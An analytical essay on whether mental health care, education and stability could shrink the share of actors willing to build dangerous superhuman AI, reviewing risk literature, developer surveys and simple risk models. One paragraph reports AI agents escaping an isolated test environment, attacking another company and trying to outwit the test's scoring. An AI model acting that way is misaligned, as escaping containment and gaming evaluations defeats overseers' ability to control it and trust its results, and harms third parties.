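# Would better mental health care, education and political stability mean fewer builders of dangerous AI?

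## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering, business and military planning. No such system exists yet. Older papers often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. AGI is a system at or above the human level in many domains, and these papers treat it as the step that would lead to superintelligence.

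Some people fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe even without being hostile. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, describe two ways this could happen. People may hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems do the work better and more cheaply, until nobody can practically take the decisions back. Or the systems may improve very suddenly, for instance by designing their own successors, and leave no time to correct mistakes. In both cases, the danger is that the systems' goals may not match human goals. Extra resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a powerful system whose goals do not include human survival could take what people need to live. No one knows how to write human values into a machine completely enough to rule this out. The survey also describes researchers who think AGI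 is too remote to worry about, or no more dangerous than other technologies.

Whether a catastrophe of this kind happens depends partly on who builds the system and how. "Dangerous AI" means superhuman AI whose builders lack good grounds for believing that it will stay under control or serve human interests. An "actor" is any person, company, group or state that could decide to build such AI or contribute to building it. An actor is able if it has the money, computing power and skill, and willing if it would build dangerous AI if it could. The danger arises only when ability and willingness are combined. A doomsday cult with a few laptops is willing but not able, while a large technology company may be able but decline.

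The claim is that better mental health care, more education and greater political stability would make the world safer by reducing the fraction of actors who would build dangerous AI given the chance, or the "willing share". Limits on computer chips instead target actors' ability to build it. No one seems to have defended the claim in exactly this form. Its parts come from several writers, most of whom were discussing other technologies or other remedies.

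### A chain of four links

For the claim to be true, four things have to hold together:

1. The intervention changes people.
2. The people it changes include potential builders of dangerous AI.
3. Fewer of those people build it or help to build it.
4. The risk falls by an amount that matters.

A programme can do a great deal of good without reducing the number of people who build dangerous AI. A clinic may cure thousands of patients of depression, none of whom would have worked on AI. A potential builder may become calmer and better informed and still go on building. The programme could even have the opposite effect, since better health or more knowledge may also make that person a more capable engineer.

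One difficulty with the last link is that when one actor declines the work, another may do it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that making only some AGIs safe is not enough, because most of them, perhaps nearly all, must either be safe or lack the means to do considerable harm. By the same reasoning, a world with ninety reckless builders may be hardly safer than one with a hundred.

### Who would destroy the world?

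The philosopher Émile Torres makes the most direct case for studying people as well as technology. An existential risk is a possible event that would end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, and in *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) complains that scholars of such risks had catalogued the weapons and neglected the people who might use them. Torres imagines two worlds. World A has many kinds of weapons powerful enough to destroy the world, and virtually every citizen can get them. World B has a single such weapon, and only a quarter of the population can get it. World B looks safer to anyone who considers only the technology, but it is riskier if its people are psychopaths and those in world A are peaceful.

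The example is persuasive because it is extreme. It compares a population of only pacifists with one of only psychopaths, a difference no clinic or school system produces. It shows that character matters, but not how much a modest shift in a mixed population would achieve.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), a longer paper from the same year, gives the idea its name. It defines an agential risk as the part of a danger that comes from who holds a technology and what they would do with it. The paper divides this risk into terror, where someone intends the catastrophe, and error, where someone causes it by accident. Only an unusual person would deliberately cause human extinction, because he or she would have to be willing to die and also want everyone else dead. That rules out most states and most political terrorists, whose aims depend on their own people surviving, as the Irish Republican Army's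 aims in Northern Ireland did.

Five categories remain, some of them dangerous because they might wreck civilisation without killing everyone:

- **Idiosyncratic actors**, who have private grievances. The examples are the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 and a Colorado welder who flattened buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer. Torres thinks that this category has the most potential members.
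- **Ecoterrorists**, who want to save the biosphere from humans or from industry.
- **Religious terrorists**, above all apocalyptic groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.
- **Rogue states**, which might impose a permanent worldwide tyranny.
- **Superintelligence** itself, once it makes its own choices.

Elsewhere Torres adds negative utilitarians, who believe morality aims to minimise suffering and might conclude that a world without people would be best. But in the paper on agential risks, Torres concedes that no notable religious group has so far combined the wish to die with the wish to kill everyone. None of the people in the paper's examples was an AI developer. The examples show that a few people want mass destruction, but not that such people build advanced AI.

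The typology has a gap where AI builders should be, because it lists the machine as the agent. It mentions programmers who deliberately made a hostile machine only in a parenthesis, as people who would also count as agential risks. Programmers who made one by mistake belong under error, and Torres believes that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. This matters for the claim because kindness does not prevent accidents. In the shorter article, Torres sees no apparent connection between moral character and avoiding error, and adds a calculation about people who might press a doomsday button by mistake.

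The two pieces differ on whether greater intelligence would help. The article cites studies that link higher general intelligence to fewer accidents, and suggests cognitive enhancement as a supplement to moral enhancement. The paper argues that intelligence has no strong connection with avoiding error, since humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, have caused climate change and invented most of the ways in which they might perish. Both observations may be right if intelligence makes people less likely to make mistakes at a given task but more likely to take on dangerous tasks. A supporter of education would need the first effect to outweigh the second.

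Torres comes close to making the claim about political stability, expecting droughts, food shortages and mass migration to feed apocalyptic movements. Such movements tend to arise when a group feels its identity is threatened and sees no ordinary way out. Torres then asks whether a malevolent superintelligence is more likely to emerge in a world crushed by environmental catastrophes or in one where civilisation works properly. The implied answer is the first, but Torres gives no evidence for it, and the working civilisation would also be the one with the chip factories and research budgets needed to build a superintelligence.

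Other writers have considered changing what people want. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers a level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation. He worries partly about an "apocalyptic residual", the small number of actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. His headings list "preference modification" alongside giving up technologies, preventive policing and global governance. In reply, Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, proposes to shrink the residual by deradicalising people and freeing them from totalitarian beliefs. His proposal closely resembles the claim, but deradicalisation targets people who already hold extreme views, whereas mental health care and schooling are broad measures. Another difference is that the residual consists of actors who want destruction, which may not describe many people who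 work on AI.

Torres (2023) later took a broader view in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorting dangerous agents by their goals: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off an apocalyptic war, or to cause extinction. Torres then asks who would bear most responsibility if a catastrophe had happened, and recommends combining the study of such agents with Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom", mainly large and powerful institutions that endanger the world without intending to end it.

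### Why anyone would build dangerous AI

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and groups who might specifically want a harmful AI. Three of them make mental health care look relevant: doomsday cults, depressed people who seek suicide by AI, and psychopaths who want a place in the history books. The rest are mostly of a different kind: militaries, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly, would-be world rulers, hackers, criminals, people who deny that AI is a risk and so ignore caution, and safety researchers who might make a problematic AI to justify their funding.

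Pistono and Yampolskiy call the list far from comprehensive. It includes no cases and no estimate of how common each kind of builder is, so it isn't evidence that treating depression would mean even one fewer builder. The list is more useful for the range of motives it includes, though it doesn't separate them. A cult that wants the end of the world and a sceptic who thinks the danger is imaginary may build the same machine, but what changes one's mind may not affect the other. Three reasons for building dangerous AI should be distinguished.

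Some actors may want to cause harm. They include apocalyptic cults and the idiosyncratic killers in Torres's typology. Althaus and Baumann, who study malevolent people in positions of power, would add some rulers. If mental health care reduces the number of builders by changing what people want, it should do so among these actors.

A sane, generous and well-liked person may build a dangerous AI, wrongly believing that it is safe. Because the mistaken belief is about a technical matter, education looks more promising than therapy, but it would have to address that belief. A computer science degree might leave the mistake uncorrected and give the person the skill to act on it.

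An actor may instead feel forced by competition. It sees the danger but expects a rival to finish first, and goes ahead because it prefers its own AI to the rival's. When developers become less cautious for fear of one another, their competition is called a race. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the economist James Miller that each developer takes more risk when there are more of them, since each can reason that if it does not take a risk, somebody else will. Some of the militaries and governments on the list of would-be makers of malevolent AI may also belong here, since a general who fears a neighbour's programme can start one without malice. Political stability might ease that fear if it brought more trust between states, but order within one state might just as well make it a stronger competitor.

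People in the same company can have different reasons, and one person can have several. A founder may join the race out of fear, then come to believe that the product is safe because the belief makes the work bearable. An intervention that removed one of these motives could leave the founder's decision to build unchanged.

### Changing the economy that builds the AI

The ecologist Pueyo (2018) makes the argument closest to the claim in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. He assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving a superintelligent machine the goals they choose, then asks which goals would win in an economy where firms compete with almost no political restraint.

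His answer runs through retained earnings, the part of its income that a firm keeps and can use to grow. For all firms together he writes

RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

where F is output, which depends on natural resources, labour L and capital K; w is wages; i is what the firms pay to the households that own capital; δ is depreciation; and g is net taxes. Firms that keep more grow faster and displace the others. So competition favours high output and pushes down everything after the minus signs, including wages and taxes. With sufficiently advanced AI the process need not stop at the workers. Managers become replaceable, and a firm that pays dividends loses ground to one that pays none, until even the owners have no secure place.

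The origin of the goal matters for the willing share, because in this scenario nobody chooses endless growth. It emerges from selection among firms, whatever their managers want. A kinder chief executive would not change the result, since a firm that sacrificed growth to kindness would lose out to one that did not. Pueyo therefore doubts that rules at the edges of the market would be enough. He wants an economy that rewards altruism, collective responsibility and sufficiency, in line with degrowth, a movement that rejects unlimited economic growth as a goal. One practical tool he proposes is a "common good balance sheet", which scores each firm's social and environmental conduct for customers and governments to use. The score might include a measure of how dangerous the firm's software is.

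He turns to individuals only after this. He hopes that changed values in firms, governments and social movements will make it easier for personal values to change, and that fewer people will then develop undesirable forms of AI. He also hopes that those who carry on will be more likely to have friends and colleagues who notice and interfere, which could work even if a stubborn few never changed their minds. He suggests, too, that weaker competition would slow innovation to a more manageable pace.

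Pueyo argues that the change must be systemic, from the individual to international trade, with markets under democratic control. It must also come before a point of no return, which he thinks could arrive well before superintelligence, as societies grow dependent on automated firms. He sees reason for optimism because the rich are also in danger and may therefore help. His whole case rests on a thought experiment, and he covers the step from changed values to fewer builders in a few sentences that begin with "Hopefully".

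It also fits awkwardly with the three interventions. Mental health care and schooling start with individuals, whom he expects to change last. He also calls for replacing an economic order, and a very politically stable society might be good at keeping the one it has.

### What the surveys recommend

Two broad reviews of proposed responses to AI risk show how little attention general social improvement has received. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 33-page survey has only two short paragraphs on fostering positive values. One reports the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that AGIs are more likely to reflect good values if society holds them, which concerns the machines' values rather than the number of people building them. The other discusses moral enhancement, the use of technology to give people better motives and weaken their destructive impulses. This is relevant to people's willingness to build dangerous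 AI, but it is very different from ordinary schooling or health care.

The same authors doubt that anyone can reliably instil chosen values in people. They cite work that found therapy for psychopaths ineffective, along with a more hopeful reviewer. They also note that most cult members eventually leave and that large-scale social engineering meets resistance even under dictators. They use these cases to show how hard it would be to instil values in an AGI, but the cases bear at least as directly on the first step of the argument. But if indoctrination wears off, as the cult example suggests, some willing actors may stop being willing without any help.

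For the medium term, they prefer regulation, merging humans with machines, confining AGIs, building AGIs that only answer questions, and giving AGIs motives that make them easier to control. For the long term, they favour machines that learn human values or have human-like minds. They return to willingness when discussing regulation, which they expect to fail if developers privately regard the rules as a nuisance. So the people who work in the field may need persuading, as well as their governments.

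The other review, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), covers measures that might make every AI in the world safe, including bans, limits on scarce inputs such as chip factories and supercomputers, a first AI that prevents others, and networks of AIs that police one another. It lists general improvement among eight "tangential measures" that may help but do not guarantee safety. Two of the eight fit the claim. One is raising the "sanity waterline", meaning the general level of rational thinking among the public, researchers and policymakers, and the other is lowering enmity around the world. The review also lists lower enmity among ways to make an AI race safer.

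That list also includes the closest thing in either review to evidence that willingness to build dangerous technology can change. Turchin and colleagues cite the stigma on landmines, which led even countries outside the treaty against them to reduce production, and suggest a similar stigma on self-improving AI. The precedent involves states and a moral norm against one kind of weapon, so it supports targeted pressure more than it supports better mental health care or education. The comparison is also limited because AI developers can expect larger profits than landmine makers could.

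Neither review ends by recommending broad social improvement. Turchin and colleagues finish with five technical or organisational approaches, including AI services made of many narrow tools and safety sold as a service. Both reviews also contain reasons to expect some improvements to backfire. Turchin and colleagues say that the 2008 recession had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development, and that only an economic collapse large enough to disrupt world trade would slow it much. This suggests that stability protects builders of dangerous AI as well as everyone else. Similarly, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that if cognitive enhancement makes humanity better at solving problems, it will also make dangerous technologies easier to develop.

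## Who is trying to build superhuman AI now, and why?

Nobody has a full list of the people trying to build superhuman AI. The nearest thing is a pair of surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which counted projects aiming at AGI. Both predate ChatGPT, which turned general-purpose AI into a mass-market business, so they are out of date. They are still useful because they recorded what the people behind each project said they wanted.

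For the first survey, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) searched journals, conference proceedings, websites and news stories for every active project. He found 45, across 30 countries. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute called 45 a lower bound, because he could find only projects that had published something about themselves.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the search with more sources, including a database of start-ups and a site where programmers share code. They counted 72 projects in 37 countries. Nearly all of the increase from the earlier count of 45 came from better searching. With the new information, they identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 others had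 started in the meantime.

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted projects that were working towards AGI and had shown some activity in the previous three years. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, unless those groups said they were aiming at AGI, because there were too many to check one by one. The survey therefore missed groups that were heading towards AGI without using the word. The team listed separately the many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other evidence of working on it. These groups may have wanted to build AGI, but they lacked the ability.

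Groups in the United States led 32 of the 72 projects, groups in China five and groups in the United Kingdom four. Groups in Iran, Pakistan and Ukraine led one each. Private companies ran or helped to run 39, universities 15 and governments three. Most projects were small. Thirty had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had about fifty or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, and two Swiss-based projects that aimed to simulate the brain.

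### The frontier in late 2026

OpenAI and DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, are still among the leading developers. Anthropic, the other company most often mentioned in the current debate, is not on the 2020 list because former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. Such a list can therefore miss a company that becomes one of the main developers within six years. Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China also train large general-purpose models.

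Cost now separates these companies from hobbyists. A developer that wants to keep up needs billions of dollars for data centres full of specialised chips, as well as people who know how to train frontier models. For now, only a small number of companies can build these models, along with any state rich enough to copy them.

It is hard to know whether any state is secretly trying to build superhuman AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that nine projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research, and found no sign of any government pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. But they relied on public information, which would not reveal a classified programme. Their finding is also six years old, and the rivalry between the United States and China gives both governments a reason to reconsider whether to pursue AGI.

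The evidence on education is indirect, because neither survey recorded anyone's degrees. Universities backed 15 of the 72 projects, and the researchers whom companies compete to hire tend to publish at scientific conferences, which usually takes years of advanced study. So it is reasonable to think that most people building frontier AI are highly educated. The surveys include no data on the builders' mental health.

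The people trying to build superhuman AI are few, and they already tend to be well paid and well educated. They may be among the people a broad social programme would change least.

### What the builders say they want

Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded the goals that each project's members stated publicly. Some projects had several goals, so the numbers add up to more than 72.

| Stated goal | Number of projects |
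|---|---|
| To benefit humanity | 38 |
| To gain knowledge, or for the intellectual achievement | 26 |
| To benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI | 5 |
| To make a profit | 3 |
| To benefit ecosystems | 3 |
| To benefit animals | 3 |
| No goal found | 18 |

The figure for profit is surely too low. Of the 45 projects at for-profit companies, only three gave profit as a goal, although others plainly hoped to sell AGI as a product. Three companies explicitly rejected profit as a goal. The rest may have thought that "benefiting humanity" sounded better, or they may have wanted both that and profit. Stated goals are evidence of what people are willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of their motives.

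No project in the table gave military advantage or its builders' own benefit as its goal. None stated a wish to harm people either, which is mildly reassuring. But someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe would have good reason to hide it, and this method would either miss their project or record its cover story.

Most corporate projects (26 of 45) had humanitarian goals, while most academic ones (12 of 15) had intellectual goals, such as satisfying curiosity. Projects with intellectual goals also paid less attention to safety. Four of the 11 with purely intellectual goals at least acknowledged that AGI might be unsafe, compared with 11 of the 20 with purely humanitarian goals. These numbers are small, and a project can acknowledge a risk without acting on it. Still, they fit the worry that a well-meaning scientist may not be thinking about the danger. Across all 72 projects, 18 were doing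 some work on safety, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and four dismissed it. The team could not find a position for the other 38.

#### "Someone else will"

The survey had no category for people who build AI because they expect a rival to do it anyway. In 2026 this became one of the most discussed reasons, largely because of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that he told the public that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

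Coxon gave different explanations for why his two former employers are building superhuman AI. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He is only one witness, and he left in protest, so his account doesn't show how common either attitude is.

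Twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also given interviews to Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, describes several reasons for staying at these companies or leaving them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

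Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doubts that competition excuses the companies. He thinks they overstate how much of the problem is coordination, and that any of them could stop alone. This is an important reason not to take "someone else will build it" at face value. A company may sincerely fear its rivals, but that fear is also a convenient justification for what it wanted to do anyway. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the fear is a reason or an excuse, and the company's own staff might too.

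The interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Only 12 of the 22 recorded interviews were public when SMARTmania described them.

#### Escape from ageing and death

Some people want superhuman AI soon because they expect it to cure ageing. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) says he often hears people argue that AI might kill everyone, but that ageing certainly will without major progress in AI. Someone who thinks this way may count every day of delay as around 100,000 deaths that faster progress could have prevented.

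Wood suggests that visible progress against ageing would make such people less tolerant of the risk from AI. He wants donors to pay for experiments that combine several treatments in middle-aged mice, to show that medicine can extend life without superintelligence. This is quite close to reducing the share of people willing to build dangerous AI, because it would remove a motive while leaving the technology alone. Wood is the part-time executive director of the foundation that would run the experiments. He offers the link between despair about ageing and recklessness about AI as a hypothesis, without data on how many developers think this way, and he accepts that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive people to rush.

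#### A successor to humanity

A few people think AI should eventually take humanity's place, much as children take over from their parents. To them, losing control of a superhuman AI might not be a disaster if the AI were a worthy successor. The closest category in the 2020 survey is transhumanist, with five of the 72 projects. Probably fewer publicly favoured succession, since a person can want to benefit machine minds without wanting them to replace people. Others may hold the view privately.

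A clinician would need to examine someone to diagnose a mental disorder, and a newspaper quotation is not nearly enough. Nanda's reason for staying would make sense to a healthy person who shared his beliefs, even though someone who expects a one in ten chance of extinction and keeps building may seem callous or even ill. Someone who welcomes humanity's replacement may seem more so, but an unusual moral view is not a disorder.

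### What AI researchers think of the danger

Public statements come mostly from people who feel strongly, so surveys of ordinary researchers are a useful check. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has run the largest series, with four rounds since 2016. The latest took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the findings, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, the organisers analysed 1,580 responses.

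For the best-known question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Because the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, someone who expects humans to survive but lose all power for good would also give a high number.

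A response rate of 10% could leave the results quite biased, because researchers who worry about AI may be keener to answer a survey about its future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%, although the wording and answer format also differed somewhat. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern somewhat, but worried and unworried people within each group may still have responded at different rates.

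Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported the objection that asking about extinction in this way inflates the danger. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. Even a perfect sample would not make the answers reliable forecasts, since no one has experience predicting human extinction. The answers are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen, and their beliefs are what matter for estimating the willing share.

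When another study used an open question to survey more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry mostly about something else. This may help explain how people keep working in the field.

Researchers disagree about whether AI development should slow down. AI Impacts asked them which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. They agreed far more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

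A newer but much smaller survey by Cybernews, a technology news site, suggests more support for restraint. It covered 103 researchers, questioned online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. He may be describing the same 103 people and including those who wanted a complete halt. Because there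 were so few respondents and the question was different, I would not treat either figure as proof that opinion has shifted since 2024.

These surveys probably underrepresent the people who matter most. The AI Impacts organisers think their sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences they drew on. Some of those researchers have given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic, and that he considers today's models low-risk. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Irving puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three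 years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People with alarming estimates are more likely to make the news, so these three can't be taken as typical of their colleagues. They do show that some people who believe in the danger still work at companies that may create it.

### Which reasons fit the known builders?

Of the three reasons for building dangerous AI, a wish to cause harm is the least supported by evidence. No frontier developer is known to want a catastrophe, though one new piece of evidence could change that. The doomsday cultists and vengeful loners described in the literature do not currently control the data centres used to build frontier AI.

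Mistaken confidence has more support. It fits the projects that dismissed safety concerns in 2020 and Coxon's description of many people at OpenAI. An incident in July 2026 also shows how a company can misjudge its control over a system without meaning harm. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to outwit it. The agents were not superhuman AI, but the failure was the kind of accident Torres calls error.

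Competition fits Coxon's description of Anthropic. It also fits what happened in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. In a race, we would expect rivals to keep going even if they both wanted to slow down. But we would also expect them to call for a slowdown and keep going if they were trying to look responsible, which is why Irving's objection matters.

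Some builders are neither malicious nor mistaken about the technology, and no rival is forcing them to build it. Someone who hopes to escape death may understand the danger and accept it. So may an investor who wants the profits, or a scientist who wants to know whether superhuman AI is possible. They are risking other people's lives as well as their own. Treating depression would not obviously change their minds, and they would learn little from a course on AI safety. They might change their minds if they thought differently about what they owe to everyone else.

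Today's builders appear to be mostly well-educated employees of rich firms in stable countries, motivated by competition, confidence or a willingness to gamble. The firms' wealth is hard to dispute, and the location of most projects is fairly clear. The education of their staff is a reasonable inference. The evidence is weakest on motives, because it consists of public statements, a few interviews and the accounts of people who quit.

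The description also treats all employees as equally influential. A company may have thousands of staff, but a few executives and investors decide whether to train the next model. We learn almost nothing about these decision-makers from surveys of researchers. If one of them had an unusual desire for power, an average over the whole workforce would not show it.

### If building became cheap

All of this depends on how much a frontier model costs to build. At present, anyone who wants to build one has to persuade investors to pay for it and skilled people to work on it, and some of them may notice if the founder wants to end the world. If building one became cheap, that check would disappear, and people whom no company would hire could do it too.

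Rare motives could matter much more if many more people were able to build dangerous AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would build a destructive AI on purpose, and that ability is unrelated to motive. Among 10,000 able people, there would be about a 1% chance that even one would do it, while among 100 million, about a hundred would. Mental health care and the prevention of extremism would then have a group to reach that mostly doesn't exist today.

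Some of what such people would need is already easy to get. In 2020, 33 of the 72 projects had put at least some of their code online for anyone to use. Code is of limited use without chips, but cheaper chips or more efficient methods would make it more useful. AI researchers seem to take the general problem seriously. In the AI Impacts survey, roughly 70% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in dangerous groups using AI to get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. However, the question about dangerous groups was about using AI that someone else has made, which is much easier than building a superhuman one.

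Timing limits what better mental health care, education and political stability could prevent. Unless a small group discovers a method that the large companies have missed, the first superhuman AI will probably come from someone who can afford to build it while it is still expensive. By the time a lone misanthrope could afford one, the first builders would already have succeeded or failed at keeping theirs under control.

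## How much would fewer willing actors lower the risk?

A clinic or school that persuaded one in ten potential builders to stop would be remarkably successful, but the effect on everyone else's safety would depend on which builders remained and whether other people took over the work.

The answer also depends on what counts as a useful effect. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. By that measure, almost any reduction matters. But a lower risk this year may only delay the catastrophe a little. A stricter standard would require a programme either to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens by at least about one percentage point, or to delay it long enough for someone to make AI safer. The one-point threshold is arbitrary, but a much smaller effect would be impossible to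 distinguish from errors in the estimate.

### Many independent actors

Suppose that n actors could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same probability p of doing so in a given period, whatever the others do. The chance that one actor does not cause it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. So

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Torres imagines a world of ten billion people in which 500 have a button that would destroy everything, and each of the 500 has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. Although only 0.000005% of humanity has a button, the chance of destruction within the decade is about 99%. The table shows what happens if fewer people have a button. The last column assumes that accidents are equally likely at any time.

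| People with a button | Chance of catastrophe in a decade | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 1.4 years |
| 250 | 92% | 2.8 years |
| 50 | 39% | 14 years |
| 5 | 5% | 138 years |

Halving the group from 500 to 250 lowers the risk by only about seven percentage points. If the world could survive every press, we would expect five in a decade from 500 people and two or three from 250, but a single press is enough to destroy it. A 10% cut, to 450 people, lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point. Survival becomes more likely than not only if more than 430 of the 500 people lose their buttons.

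Halving the group always doubles the waiting time, but if the group is large, the wait may still be very short. Halving a small group lowers the risk much more. Going from ten people to five nearly halves the chance of catastrophe in a decade, from 9.6% to 4.9%. The effect depends on n multiplied by p, the expected number of catastrophes. When this is well below one, the risk falls nearly in proportion to the number of actors, but when it is well above one, the risk hardly changes.

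Nobody knows p for builders of superhuman AI, so the 99% isn't a forecast. Torres's case is about accidents, but the same arithmetic applies to people who build dangerous AI on purpose, if n counts only those who are both willing and able.

A physician's model of engineered diseases leads to a similar conclusion. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used one number for how deadly a civilisation's biotechnology is and another for its psychology and social conditions. Even with optimistic values for the second number, he found that human civilisation would typically last only decades to centuries. This is one of the few calculations of its kind to include social improvement, but it covers biology rather than AI, and its results depend on values that nobody can measure well.

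### When the actors are not independent

AI developers hire from one another, read the same research, watch what their rivals do, and depend on some of the same facts about the world. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to cause an accident. In their model, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions hold: an AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself, someone builds the AI that starts this process, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from doing harm.

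The first of these conditions is the same for every project. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can build such a system this decade, and that Torres's numbers apply if somebody can. The risk is then about 50% with 500 actors and 46% with 250, and no number of extra actors can push it above 50%. The shared condition therefore makes halving a large group even less useful. These figures are only an illustration, because Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for their conditions.

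In their model, the first superintelligence might instead stop all later ones, so that only the first builder counts. If ten equally fast developers include four reckless ones, there is a 40% chance that a reckless one finishes first. Making one of the four careful lowers the chance to 30%. If that developer leaves the field instead, three of the remaining nine are reckless and the chance is 33%. A modest change in the share of willing developers could therefore affect the risk a great deal, if it includes developers near the front. In a race, p may also rise with the number of rivals, an effect that "Racing to the precipice" models.

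The formula also gives every actor the same p, although real actors differ. With 99 fairly careful builders, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one reckless builder with a 30% chance, the total risk would be about 37%. Removing fifty of the careful builders would lower it to 33%, while removing the reckless one would lower it to 9%. A broad programme could therefore halve the number of builders and leave most of the danger in place, if the people it changed were those easiest to persuade.

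### Falling costs

Torres's 500 people are a fixed group, but the number of actors who can build a given kind of AI tends to grow as it becomes cheaper. Suppose that the number of able actors multiplies by g every year while the willing share stays the same. Then a programme cuts the willing share by a fraction c, once and permanently. The number of actors who are both willing and able drops, then grows again at the old rate. It is back where it started after T years, when g^T = 1/(1 − c). So

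T = ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. T is the time by which the programme delays any given level of danger. If the number of able actors triples every year, a 10% cut buys about five weeks and a 50% cut about seven and a half months.

| Able actors multiply each year by | Delay from a 10% cut | Delay from a 50% cut | Delay from a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 months | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |
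| 2 | 8 weeks | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 5 weeks | 7½ months | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 17 days | 3½ months | 1 year |

The delay is the same whether the programme starts with a hundred willing actors or a million. If the number of able actors tripled every year, the programme would have to cut the willing share by two-thirds every year to keep the number of willing and able actors steady, and few social programmes change anything that fast.

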